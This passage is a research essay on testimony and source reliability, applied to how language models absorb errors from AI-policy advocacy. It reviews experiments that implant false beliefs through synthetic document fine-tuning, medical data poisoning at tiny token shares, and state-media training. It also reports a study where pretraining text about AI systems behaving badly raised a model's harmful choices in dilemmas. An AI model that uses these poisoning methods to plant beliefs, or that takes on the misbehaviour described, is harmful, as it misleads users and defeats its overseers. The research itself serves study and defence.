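The starting counts of 8 and 2 assume some level of trust in a stranger, and philosophers disagree about how much a stranger deserves. David Hume wrote that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from what others report (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). He and later "reductionists" nonetheless hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves rest on testimony (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*). Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think a hearer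 may believe what people say unless something counts against it.

Reductionists accuse their opponents of permitting gullibility. If trust is the default, a reader is entitled to believe an anonymous blogger just because nothing in the post looks suspicious. Non-reductionists reply that reductionism is too strict. A three-year-old has no independent evidence that parents tell the truth, and a traveller asking a passer-by for directions has very little, yet both seem entitled to believe what they're told. Some philosophers take a middle position, either that adults need reasons to trust a speaker but small children don't, or that weak reasons are enough if the speaker is in fact reliable.

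A language model is in a worse position than the three-year-old, because nearly everything it has learned came from other people's writing. Strict reductionism would leave it with hardly any justified beliefs. Law is a partial exception, because the text of SB 53 creates the legal requirements rather than reporting them. A model that compares a campaign page with an accurate copy of the statute is therefore checking the page against the law itself, not just against another person's account.

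In Olsson's model, the dispute is about the starting counts of right and wrong claims. A reader with no presumption either way might start at 1 right and 1 wrong, an expected accuracy of 0.5, so an unknown author's claim would not change the reader's belief. After ten checks with six claims right, that reader expects an accuracy of 0.58, while a reader who started at 8 and 2 expects 0.70. After a hundred checks with sixty right, they expect 0.60 and 0.62. Default trust therefore matters most for a source without a record, such as a campaign that started last month. The sensible starting point for such a group is the average record of similar groups, but nobody has measured it.

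### When a wrong date matters

A source's reliability varies by topic, so a single accuracy figure for each source is too crude. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends, who are very reliable about what music they like and less so about politics. A campaigner may likewise be poor at dates but good at explaining what a law requires.

Suppose that five of the ten checked claims were dates, four of them wrong, and the other five were correct descriptions of what various laws require. Pooling the claims gives an expected accuracy of 0.7 for both kinds. Keeping separate counts, each starting from 8 right and 2 wrong, gives 0.6 for dates and 0.87 for descriptions of laws. The author's next date then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is weak evidence, while the next description of a law has one of 6.5. But five checks of each kind are few, and an author who is careless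 about one kind of claim tends to be careless about others, so the right figures lie somewhere between the pooled and the separate ones.

A wrong date is often little reason to doubt an author's other claims or understanding of a law. A bill such as SB 53 has several dates, and a writer can easily pick the wrong one. The date may also have been right when the author wrote it, before a legislature moved the deadline.

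Some date errors deserve more attention. If several wrong dates match the same unreliable website, the author probably copied from it, and other facts may have come from there too. An argument can also depend on a date, such as one that companies have only a month to comply.

Errors that all favour the cause are more worrying still. If careless slips were equally likely to help or hurt the cause, four slips would all help it only one time in sixteen, so four helpful slips suggest a slant, though not necessarily dishonesty. In the campaign paragraph, the invented inspector makes a demanding national law look like a small step, which helps the cause, while the false date of March doesn't. The inspector is therefore a stronger reason than the date to doubt what the author writes about other laws.

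### Copies and independent witnesses

Suppose ten websites report that a state senator has promised to vote for a bill, and each report on its own has a likelihood ratio of 4. If ten reporters heard the promise separately, the ratios multiply to 4¹⁰, or about a million, and a belief of 50 percent becomes nearly certain. If one campaign issued a press release and the other nine websites reprinted it, the combined ratio is still 4, and the belief should rise only to 80 percent.

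Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves the point for two believers, and the proof works equally well for two pages. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first page asserts it, and Y the event that the second does. Then

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

where the bar means "given". The first factor is 4. If the second website reprints everything the first one publishes, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so the factor is 1 and the page adds nothing. It doesn't have to reprint everything. A website that passes on 40 percent of the first site's claims, true and false alike, contributes 0.4 / 0.4, which is also 1. The second page adds evidence only if it is more likely to repeat the claim when the claim is true.

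Many websites fall between these cases because their editors sometimes check claims. The table assumes that each of nine further sites either reprints the release unchecked or checks the claim independently. A site that checks is assumed to assert the claim 80 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false.

| How often each of the nine sites checks | Likelihood ratio of all ten | Belief, starting from 50% |
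|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 80% |
| One time in ten | 7 | 88% |
| Half the time | 154 | 99.4% |
| Always | 1,048,576 | 99.9999% |

The bottom row depends heavily on the ten reports being independent. Suppose they look independent, but the reader allows a 1 percent chance that they all come from one press release. The likelihood ratio then falls from about a million to 57, and the belief falls to about 98 percent. Nearly all of the remaining doubt comes from that 1 percent, so asking where the reports came from is more useful than finding an eleventh.

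Checking for copied sentences isn't enough to establish that sources are independent. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes experts who decide autonomously from experts who have different perspectives, and values both kinds of independence. Ten campaigners might each read the same summary from a law firm, think it over for themselves and write about it in their own words. If the summary is wrong, they will probably all be wrong.

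However, copied beliefs can sometimes count as evidence. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, suggest that if many people believe in global warming because they defer to one expert, the size of that following should still raise a reader's confidence somewhat. This is compatible with Goldman's proof if the followers chose their expert with some care, because good experts, and therefore true claims, are then more likely to attract followers. Websites that reprint every press release they receive take no such care.

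In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source chooses at random each time whether to assert the claim, so two assertions from the same source have a likelihood ratio of 7, against 16 for two independent sources. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) instead treats unreliable sources as systematically biased, which is closer to how a committed advocate behaves. If an unreliable campaigner is certain to assert the claim every time, a is 1, and the ratio stays at 2.5 however often the campaigner repeats it.

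Further accusations can even reduce the force of earlier ones. Bovens and Hartmann show that this happens when the source is probably unreliable and likely to confirm any claim. As an invented example, suppose 30 percent of careless laboratories and 10 percent of careful ones have a leak, and that the same rates apply, independently, to missing a reporting deadline. A campaign group has a 30 percent chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a 90 percent chance of alleging any given failing, whether or not the failing occurred. If the group reports a leak, the belief that the laboratory is careless should rise from 50 to 52 percent. If it also alleges a missed deadline, the belief should fall to 51 percent, because the group now seems more likely to be one that would accuse the laboratory of anything.

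### Selective evidence

An advocate can also mislead with true statements. Even if the figure in the New York Times essay on the AI Impacts survey had been exact, the essay would have given a lopsided picture, because it left out the quarter of respondents who answered zero. Vallinder and Olsson assume in their model that whether a source speaks is independent of whether the claim is true. Advocates break this assumption whenever they keep quiet about an inconvenient finding.

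*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a 2007 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem with a biased coin. It lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky's answer is that the probability of a heads-biased coin could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Three possible methods give very different results:

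| How the speaker chose | What the listener learns | Probability of a heads bias |
|---|---|---|
| Picked flips 4, 6 and 9 before tossing | Three flips out of three were heads | 89% |
| Reports any three heads, if there are three | There were at least three heads in ten | 59% |
| Reports every head | There were three heads and seven tails | 6% |

The middle row describes the advocate. Even a coin biased towards tails will usually produce three heads in ten flips, so a true report of three heads is weak evidence. A campaign page that lists three studies supporting its policy is similarly weak evidence if dozens of studies exist. The reader should ask how many studies the author looked at, and whether the author would have published the list if the results had gone the other way.

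Economists who study disclosure argue that silence can be informative. Suppose laboratories' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each laboratory can choose whether to publish its score. If outsiders assume that a silent laboratory has an average score of 50, every laboratory above 50 gains by publishing. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. This happens only if outsiders know that the laboratory has a score, can verify what it publishes, and treat silence with suspicion. The first condition usually fails with campaigners, because a reader can't tell whether an author left out a contrary study or never came across it. A careless author's silence is therefore weaker evidence of contrary findings than a well-informed lobbyist's.

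People draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game in which a judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more or less than five inches. One contestant, who everyone knows wants the answer "longer", may show the judge one stick. At face value, a six-inch stick helps that contestant's case because it is longer than five inches. But if the contestant chose the longest stick available, the other four are no longer than six inches.

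Of the 723 people in the analysis, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When they saw weak evidence, their belief in the contestant's side fell to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other 238 did not expect the strongest evidence, and their average after seeing weak evidence was 50.1. So a weak argument is evidence against a conclusion only if the speaker would have known of any better evidence and would have used it.

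The usual remedy is to hear from the other side. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on this because, with two opposed advocates, someone has a motive to bring up each piece of evidence. He thinks it works almost as well as a single curious inquirer when a question has two sides, but many questions have more. SB 1047 had supporters who wanted it stronger, opponents who wanted no bill, and companies that wanted amendments, so a model that read one page from each of two camps would have missed the third.

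Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing an unwelcome argument just because an advocate selected the evidence for it. A reader who already knows the strongest evidence on both sides has no reason to imagine further hidden facts, and must weigh the advocate's facts on their merits. Language models often know this much about well-known debates, but seldom about obscure state bills.

### Three ways to weigh a flawed source

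One way to handle the campaign paragraph is to discount everything from a source with known errors. This policy is easy to apply, and it makes sense when errors share a cause, since an author who didn't check the claim about the inspector may not have checked the quotation either. But it also discards the argument for outside reviewers, which depends on neither. That loss probably matters little for a famous law, if the model has a thousand other pages on the subject, but for a little-known state bill a blanket discount may leave the model with almost no information.

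A discount should also reduce a source's weight no further than zero. In Olsson's model, a source that is wrong more often than right becomes evidence for the opposite of what it asserts. Collins and colleagues call this anti-reliability, and note that simulated societies based on the model typically polarise. The author with four errors in ten claims is still right more often than wrong, so the reversal would not apply. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that people can drift apart just because they started with different views of which sources to trust, even if their existing opinions don't affect how they read the evidence. This is another reason to base a discount on checked errors and not on which side the author takes.

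A more patient reader who judges claim by claim, accepting what the record confirms and rejecting what it contradicts, will still meet many claims they can't check. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when the hearer can't tell whether it is true, and expects such statements to make up a large part of any expert's argument. Checking facts one at a time also fails to detect selective evidence, because each fact presented is accurate.

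Goldman's remedy for the first problem is to look at the source's track record. A claim that only experts can judge now can become one that anyone can check later, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse. Similarly, a forecast of how a regulator will apply SB 53 is hard to judge today but easy to judge in two years. An author who often gets such things right has earned some trust on claims the reader can't check. A reader can therefore judge each claim individually, use the author's record for those that remain unchecked, and ask separately what the author may have left out. This keeps the sensible part of the discount without discarding claims known to be true.

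The remaining policy is to forget the source and weigh only the argument. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, another essay from 2007, Yudkowsky defends it with a chain of causes: a claim's truth tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments lead experts to believe it. Once a reader knows the argument fully, the expert's opinion adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

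He compares this to a sprinkler that runs mostly at night and makes the pavement slippery. The time of day helps someone guess whether the pavement is slippery, but not once they know the sprinkler is on, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In the same way, a geologist is more credible about rocks than a delinquent teenager, but if both present equally good technical cases and their references check out, the geologist keeps at most a minor advantage.

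The equation holds only for a reader who can follow the argument and confirm its premises, and Yudkowsky admits that no reader can do this completely. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence, which a reader can't discover by studying the evidence the expert used. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat the source's reliability as part of an argument's strength. If a campaigner argues from a conversation with an unnamed head of safety, the reader has only the campaigner's word that it took place.

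These objections do little to weaken the campaign paragraph's argument for outside reviewers, because any reader can assess its premises without trusting the author. So the author's bad record should lower belief in the unsourced quotation but barely change belief in this argument.

If an argument fails, its conclusion may still be true. Suppose a reader thought a conclusion was 50 percent likely, read an argument that raised this to 80 percent, and then found that the argument's main premise was false. The argument now has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the reader should return to 50 percent rather than drop to 20. Similarly, learning that the survey behind "half of all AI researchers" can't support that phrase removes one reason to worry about extinction, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

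The stick game shows that going below 50 would be right when the author knew the whole case and chose the best argument in it. A careless campaigner doesn't fit that description well. A model that has already read better arguments for the same conclusion also has no reason to think the bad one was the best available.

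## Training experiments on false statements and belief

A Bayesian reader considers how reliable an author is before deciding how much to believe the author's next claim. Pretraining has no such step, so a model learns to be cautious about sources only if that helps it predict text. To find out what models come to believe through this kind of training, researchers train them on statements known to be false and then question them.

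### Synthetic document fine-tuning

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers further train a finished model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One claim was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and another was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

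For each claim, the researchers started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, proposed specific documents of each kind, wrote them, and revised its drafts. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each. The researchers put a short tag at the start of every document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise the trained model brought up its new belief when answering unrelated questions. The training worked like pretraining.

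The claims fell into four classes:

| Class | Example of a false claim | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports that contradict it |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | General knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
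| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that plainly contradicts it |

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth to tell whether a model trained on a false claim believed it or only repeated it. They tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the belief by telling the model that its recent training contained something false and that it should answer from common sense, asking it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and having another model argue against it for four rounds. Finally, they examined the model's internal activity with probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to tell whether a model is processing a true or a false statement.

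Apart from the egregious errors, the model kept asserting most of the implanted claims when challenged. The warning about false training weakened the claims only slightly, and in the debates the model often tried to persuade its opponent that they were true. Extra reasoning made little difference. One model noted while reasoning that 350°F is common advice, but still settled on 450°F. The standard probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Stricter probes, trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

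The researchers also tried putting each claim in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it. The model used the claim in its work about as readily as after training, but often gave it up when challenged. This is closer to a chatbot finding a campaign page through a search. A model should therefore be easier to argue out of a false claim about SB 53 if it has only read the claim than if it learned it in training.

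### Where a wrong date or a misdescribed law belongs

The class of a false claim depends on the model as well as the claim. If a model's training data end in the summer of 2025, nothing in them contradicts the statement that SB 53 became law in March. A later model has probably been trained on the legislative record and the news coverage, so for that model the statement resembles the claim about Dustin Johnson. The claim about the state inspector is partly a false report of a recent event and partly a subtle technical error, since someone who knows the law will see the mistake but others may find it reasonable. Both errors are far more plausible than an inverse cube law, which is a concern because the plausible claims were the easiest to implant.

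Anyone with access to a model's probabilities could check this guess by applying a method from Slocum and colleagues to a list of common errors about AI laws. Before training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option and recorded how much probability it put on the false one. On most tests, that probability explained nearly 60 percent of the variation in how well the 24 claims took hold. The model's own 1-to-10 ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted much less.

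The results for events after the end of the data need careful interpretation. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so a claim that the event never happened looked plausible even before training. The scores also count only the answers the model gave, and it declined to answer about half of the open questions about these events before training and a fifth afterward.

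### Dose, repetition and apparent credibility

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of training documents and found that belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible claims was well established on direct questions, while belief in the egregious ones kept rising up to 40,000.

Few errors in AI safety advocacy are the subject of 2,000 pages, but for the plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training on a larger set, with the total amount of training held fixed. Repetition is where training differs most clearly from the rules for weighing testimony. Nine websites that reprint a press release give a careful reader no new evidence, but unless the developer removes the duplicates, each copy gives the model more training in producing the claim.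 Paraphrases of a single description were enough to change the model's direct answers, but the model applied the claim in indirect tasks only after training on many kinds of document.

An appendix to the same study is directly relevant to how much a source's reputation counts. The experiment started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story, referred to it vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. A model then improved one feature at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents were made consistent with the story or stated it more directly, and much less when they were made more realistic.

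Earlier work had suggested that models learn to trust reliable-looking documents. Slocum and colleagues also tested this, and found no strong sign of it. Documents instilled belief equally well whether they cited well-known people and institutions, invented but believable ones, or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words did lower belief on some tests, but that revision changed a lot of text at once, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

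The appendix suggests that a model can come to believe a false statement even if its author isn't respectable, and that "It bars any company from releasing a new AI model until a state inspector has approved it" is more effective training text than a hedged version of the same error. It doesn't prove that models are indifferent to sources, because the documents within each set all agreed, so the model never had to choose between a good source and a bad one.

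### When true and false text appear together

The web contains the text of SB 53 as well as pages that misdescribe it. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the proportions. They took four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and trained each one further on text about 52 well-established facts, written in the style of news, forum posts, encyclopedias and so on. In some of the passages the answer was right and in the rest a plausible wrong answer took its place. For each fact they measured

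ΔLL = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

which is positive as long as the model finds the true answer more probable. They also sorted the model's written answers into correct, false and ambiguous.

When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. The rate was 27 to 33 percent when half the passages were false, and above 55 percent when at least 90 percent were, with a peak of about 64 percent in the largest model. The abstract gives a rate above 55 percent for any false share of 50 percent or more, but the detailed results don't support that. Typically another 25 to 35 percent of answers were ambiguous. Excluding these, and assuming they were 30 percent of answers throughout, roughly 10 percent, 43 percent and 80 to 90 percent of the remaining answers were false. The models therefore came fairly close to reproducing the mixture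 they were trained on.

The average changed smoothly, but the preference for a given answer tended to stay the same over many training steps and then flip. Preferences also changed more for common, concrete facts than for specialised or time-specific ones, the opposite of what one might expect from Slocum and colleagues, whose models resisted contradictions of basic knowledge. With 52 facts, this difference is hard to interpret.

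During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action, 24 of whom were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained Qwen3.5 models on these posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The posts made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens. The researchers gave each model twelve prompts about the fires, ten of which didn't mention arson, and repeated the whole experiment three times.

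After training on the false posts, the claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the models' 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the neutral text. It was most common in answers to requests for a public briefing, appearing in 7 of 9. Only 7 of the 15 answers with the claim gave the original figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for the original number would have missed more than half of the answers containing the claim.

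The researchers next varied the number and the legal wording in the passages separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led the models to assert such arrests in 58 percent of responses, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages with the wrong number but the right legal wording never led the models to assert arrests. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to misdescribing a law. Changing a duty to report incidents into a duty to get approval is the same kind of error as changing a charge into an arrest, and a fact-checker who looks only at dates and figures will miss both.

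Tian and Rizoiu also found that a model's direct answers can differ from its behavior in a task. They trained eight models on a thousand statements per country of the form "The capital of France is Berlin", then had each one play a game. A fixed program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether France's capital was among four named cities, and picked the city on an eight-city board that best fitted the answers. In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8 percent of the time. In the game, training on false statements raised the rate at which the program picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over matched training on true statements. Short statements from a template apparently change a model's direct answers more than the information it uses in a task, which agrees with the finding that varied documents produce deeper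 belief.

Further training on the truth had the same weakness when the false statements had replaced the true ones. It brought direct answers back to at least 96.4 percent correct, but accuracy at finding the right city was only 10.8 percent, slightly worse than chance. Models that had the same corrective training but had never seen the falsehoods reached 88.4 percent. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web, accuracy on the city task after correction was 82.7 percent. These correction results come from small models and a handful of runs. They are a reason not to test only direct answers, but they don't establish how much damage a retracted campaign claim leaves behind.

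The smallest share of false training data with a reported effect is 0.001 percent. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced that share of the tokens in The Pile, a widely used training set, with medical misinformation. The resulting models produced more medical errors but scored as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained on the unaltered data. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports a 4.8 percent increase in harmful completions.

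One token in 100,000 sounds like almost nothing. But in a training set of 500 billion tokens it amounts to 5 million, the top of the range in which Slocum and colleagues saw belief emerge. The shares in these studies are fractions of very different things, so they can't be lined up on a single scale:

| Study | The false text is a share of | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | All documents in further training | 50% | Durable belief in most claims that were not egregious |
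| Churina and colleagues | Passages about the tested facts | 10% | 5 to 9% of answers false |
| Churina and colleagues | Passages about the tested facts | 50% | 27 to 33% of answers false |
| Tian and Rizoiu | All tokens in further training | 1.76% | Arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, against 1 of 36 |
| Alber and colleagues | All tokens in pretraining | 0.001% | Harmful completions up 4.8% |

For AI policy, the most relevant figure is probably the share of pages about a given law that are false, which could be high for an obscure state bill.

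### From single facts to outlooks

All of these experiments concern facts, and Slocum and colleagues caution that beliefs about how things ought to be may behave differently. Advocacy mostly concerns such beliefs. It also contains many generalisations about people, such as the claim that laboratory executives put profit before safety.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested a generalisation of this sort. They wrote four sets of documents about people who use AI assistants, based on the same 1,625 situations and differing only in the motive they gave most users: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own careers, or getting a task done. They trained a separate copy of the model Qwen3-32B on each set. The copy trained on the documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, while no other copy did so for more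 than 2 percent.

In an investment game, the same copy sent $0.08 out of $10 to a person with a record of keeping the money, but $7.19 to a random device with an identical record. It had learned to distrust people in particular. But with strangers who had no record, it sent more money than the original model did, even though its questionnaire answers were less trusting.

Even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1 percent of the training tokens and web pages the rest, the model endorsed the documents' view of users 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent after training on web pages alone. Kumar and colleagues also trained models on sad stories in which nobody was to blame. These stories did not produce the belief, so the claim about people's motives mattered and a gloomy tone wasn't sufficient. If the same is true of advocacy, a page that repeatedly describes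 AI companies as reckless could change a model's predictions about them even if it contains no checkable errors.

Writing about AI risk might also affect how a model behaves, because it describes AI systems that deceive people and seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then gave the models dilemmas, many based on well-known AI safety writing, with one acceptable and one harmful action. Models trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for models trained without most of the discussion of AI. Adding about 1 percent of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly raised the rate from 45 to 51 percent, and adding the same amount about systems that behave well cut it to 9 percent.

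The filter that produced the 14-point drop removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, including news, technical papers and science fiction about hostile machines, so the drop can't be attributed to safety advocates. The rise from 45 to 51 percent is also fragile. It disappeared on dilemmas for which the researchers had written no documents. After the usual later training for assistants, the model with added bad examples did better than the ordinary one. The benefit of good examples was much larger and persisted in both tests. Tice and colleagues measured conduct, so a model could behave perfectly in all these dilemmas and still falsely believe that SB 53 created a state inspector.

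### Political text and political views

Researchers began studying the link between training text and political opinion earlier. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of state media articles, cites 2023 work by Feng and colleagues on how left- or right-leaning training data shifts a model's behaviour. Models then were very different from current ones, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

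Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of three open models. They sampled documents, had other models classify their political leaning, and found at least 1.66 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in every data set. They also found a correlation of 0.88 between the positions in the data and the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration and the welfare state.

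This result is strong but hard to interpret. It shows that the models tend to support the policies their training text supports. It doesn't show that different text would have given them different views, and the positions in the three data sets were too similar to test this well. The eight issues don't include AI regulation.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested the effect of real persuasive text by further training Llama 2 13B, an open model with little ability in Chinese, on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. For comparison, they trained separate versions on other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and on a random sample of Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the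 government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The comparison texts also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy.

The researchers ran the experiment on Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and repeated it with the later Llama 3.1. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports a related comparison across 38 countries using GPT-5.5. The less free a country's media, the more often the model favoured those in power when asked in that country's language instead of English.

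The way government scripts spread is relevant to sincere advocacy, though the scripts themselves are not sincere advocacy. Waight and colleagues found passages matching state-coordinated media in 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set. Only 12 percent of those documents came from known government or news sites, so a model that discounted the text based on its publisher would usually miss where it originated.

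Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. AI safety campaigns have some slogans and statistics that circulate in nearly the same words, such as "half of AI researchers". But much of their writing is in English, where it competes with an enormous amount of other text.

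### Whether the results carry over to AI safety advocacy

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on real AI safety advocacy and then measured its beliefs about policy. Each existing study has part of what such an experiment needs, and the missing parts could change the result in either direction.

Real campaigners make different mistakes, unlike the synthetic documents of Slocum and colleagues, which agree with one another. If one page dates SB 53 to March, another to June and a third to September, no single wrong date gets much reinforcement. The claim about the inspector is more likely to mislead a model if many campaigns copy it, because the pages are then consistent and direct, the two features that did most to implant beliefs. The statute and any rebuttals would work against that claim. But a rebuttal may not help, since Kumar and colleagues cite work in which models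 adopted claims from documents that marked them as false.

Most of the experiments also concentrate the false text in a short period of extra training, when a model has little chance to forget it, whereas pretraining scatters a campaign's pages among billions of others. It is also unclear whether larger models are less susceptible to false text. Slocum and colleagues found that their technique worked as well or better in larger models, but Tian and Rizoiu saw the effect on decisions shrink from 14.4 to 3.1 percentage points as size increased within one family of small models.

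An experiment to fill the gap could start with real pages for and against several bills. Researchers would check every factual statement, then prepare three versions of the collection: the pages as published, the same pages with only the errors corrected, and neutral text about the same bills. They would train copies of one model on each version, mixed with web pages, and vary how much of the statute and how many rebuttals went in. If B is the model's average score on some measure of belief, then

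effect of the errors = B(as published) − B(corrected)

effect of the advocacy apart from its errors = B(corrected) − B(neutral)

The measures should include direct questions about each law, tasks that depend on it (such as planning a product launch), and policy questions that don't mention it (such as whether outside reviewers should test new models). If the errors changed the model's answers about the law but not its support for outside review, the harm would be limited to legal facts, which a search can correct. If they also raised its support for review, they would be persuading the model on policy as well as misinforming it about the law.

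Testing whether a model learns errors more readily from one side would require separate runs on supporters' and opponents' pages, with the same number of errors in each. Comparing a model whose training data end before the bills existed with one whose data cover them would distinguish learning a falsehood from overwriting a fact. Each run would also need to be repeated several times, because three runs with identical text in the bushfire experiment produced the false claim in two, five and eight answers out of twelve.

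## Training experiments on learning which sources are reliable

A model trained on both a statute and pages that misdescribe it could do better than reproduce the mix of accurate and inaccurate claims if it learned which sources are usually right. In principle, it could learn this from the training data alone. If one site's statements usually fit the rest of the data and another's usually don't, relying on the first site helps the model predict other text. Researchers have tested whether models learn this, and whether it changes how they learn from new pages afterwards.

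### Two tags and two stages of training

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, which first circulated in 2023. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of the names with invented aliases. Each definition linked an alias to a name and began with a tag, a random six-character string that stood for a source. The tags had no meaning before the experiment, so any difference in how the model treated them had to come from the training.

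| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
| Stage 1, questions and answers | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Stage 2, definition only | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Test | Does the model answer as if bgn were Darwin? | Does the model answer as if qwe were Curie? |

In the first stage, the answers always matched the definitions with the reliable tag and never the others. To benefit from a definition, the model had to connect it with questions in separate training documents, much as it would have to connect a campaign page about SB 53 with a law firm's summary.

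The second stage contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people. Nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. But when the researchers asked questions about the new aliases, the answers matched the definition more often when it had carried the reliable tag. Ordinary training in the first stage had changed what the model learned from text in the second. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small but significant, and they show its size only in graphs, without giving a number.

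The gap widened when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. On that test, the model did even better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one, a result the researchers can't explain. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

Further runs varied how often the tags were right. Tags that were right half the time had no effect, and the gap between the two sources grew as the tags became more informative. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model relied more on false definitions from the good source than on true definitions from the bad one, even though other training text contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. If models treat real publishers this way, they will pick up a respected site's rare mistakes but not a careless campaigner's correct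 statements.

The effect became noticeable in models with about one billion weights and grew with model size. It also appeared, weakly, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier, so it doesn't depend on what a model has already learned about language.

### Two possible mechanisms

One explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of a piece of text is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. For each new definition, the researchers computed

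alignment = average of cos(gradient of the definition, gradient of a question about it)

where the cosine is 1 if the two push in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. They measured this before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. Alignment was already higher for those with the reliable tag, which means that learning such a definition would also move the answers towards agreeing with it. Why the first stage produces this alignment is less clear. Training on small batches of text tends to favour aligned gradients, and the effect did weaken with larger batches, but larger batches also made the model worse at everything else.

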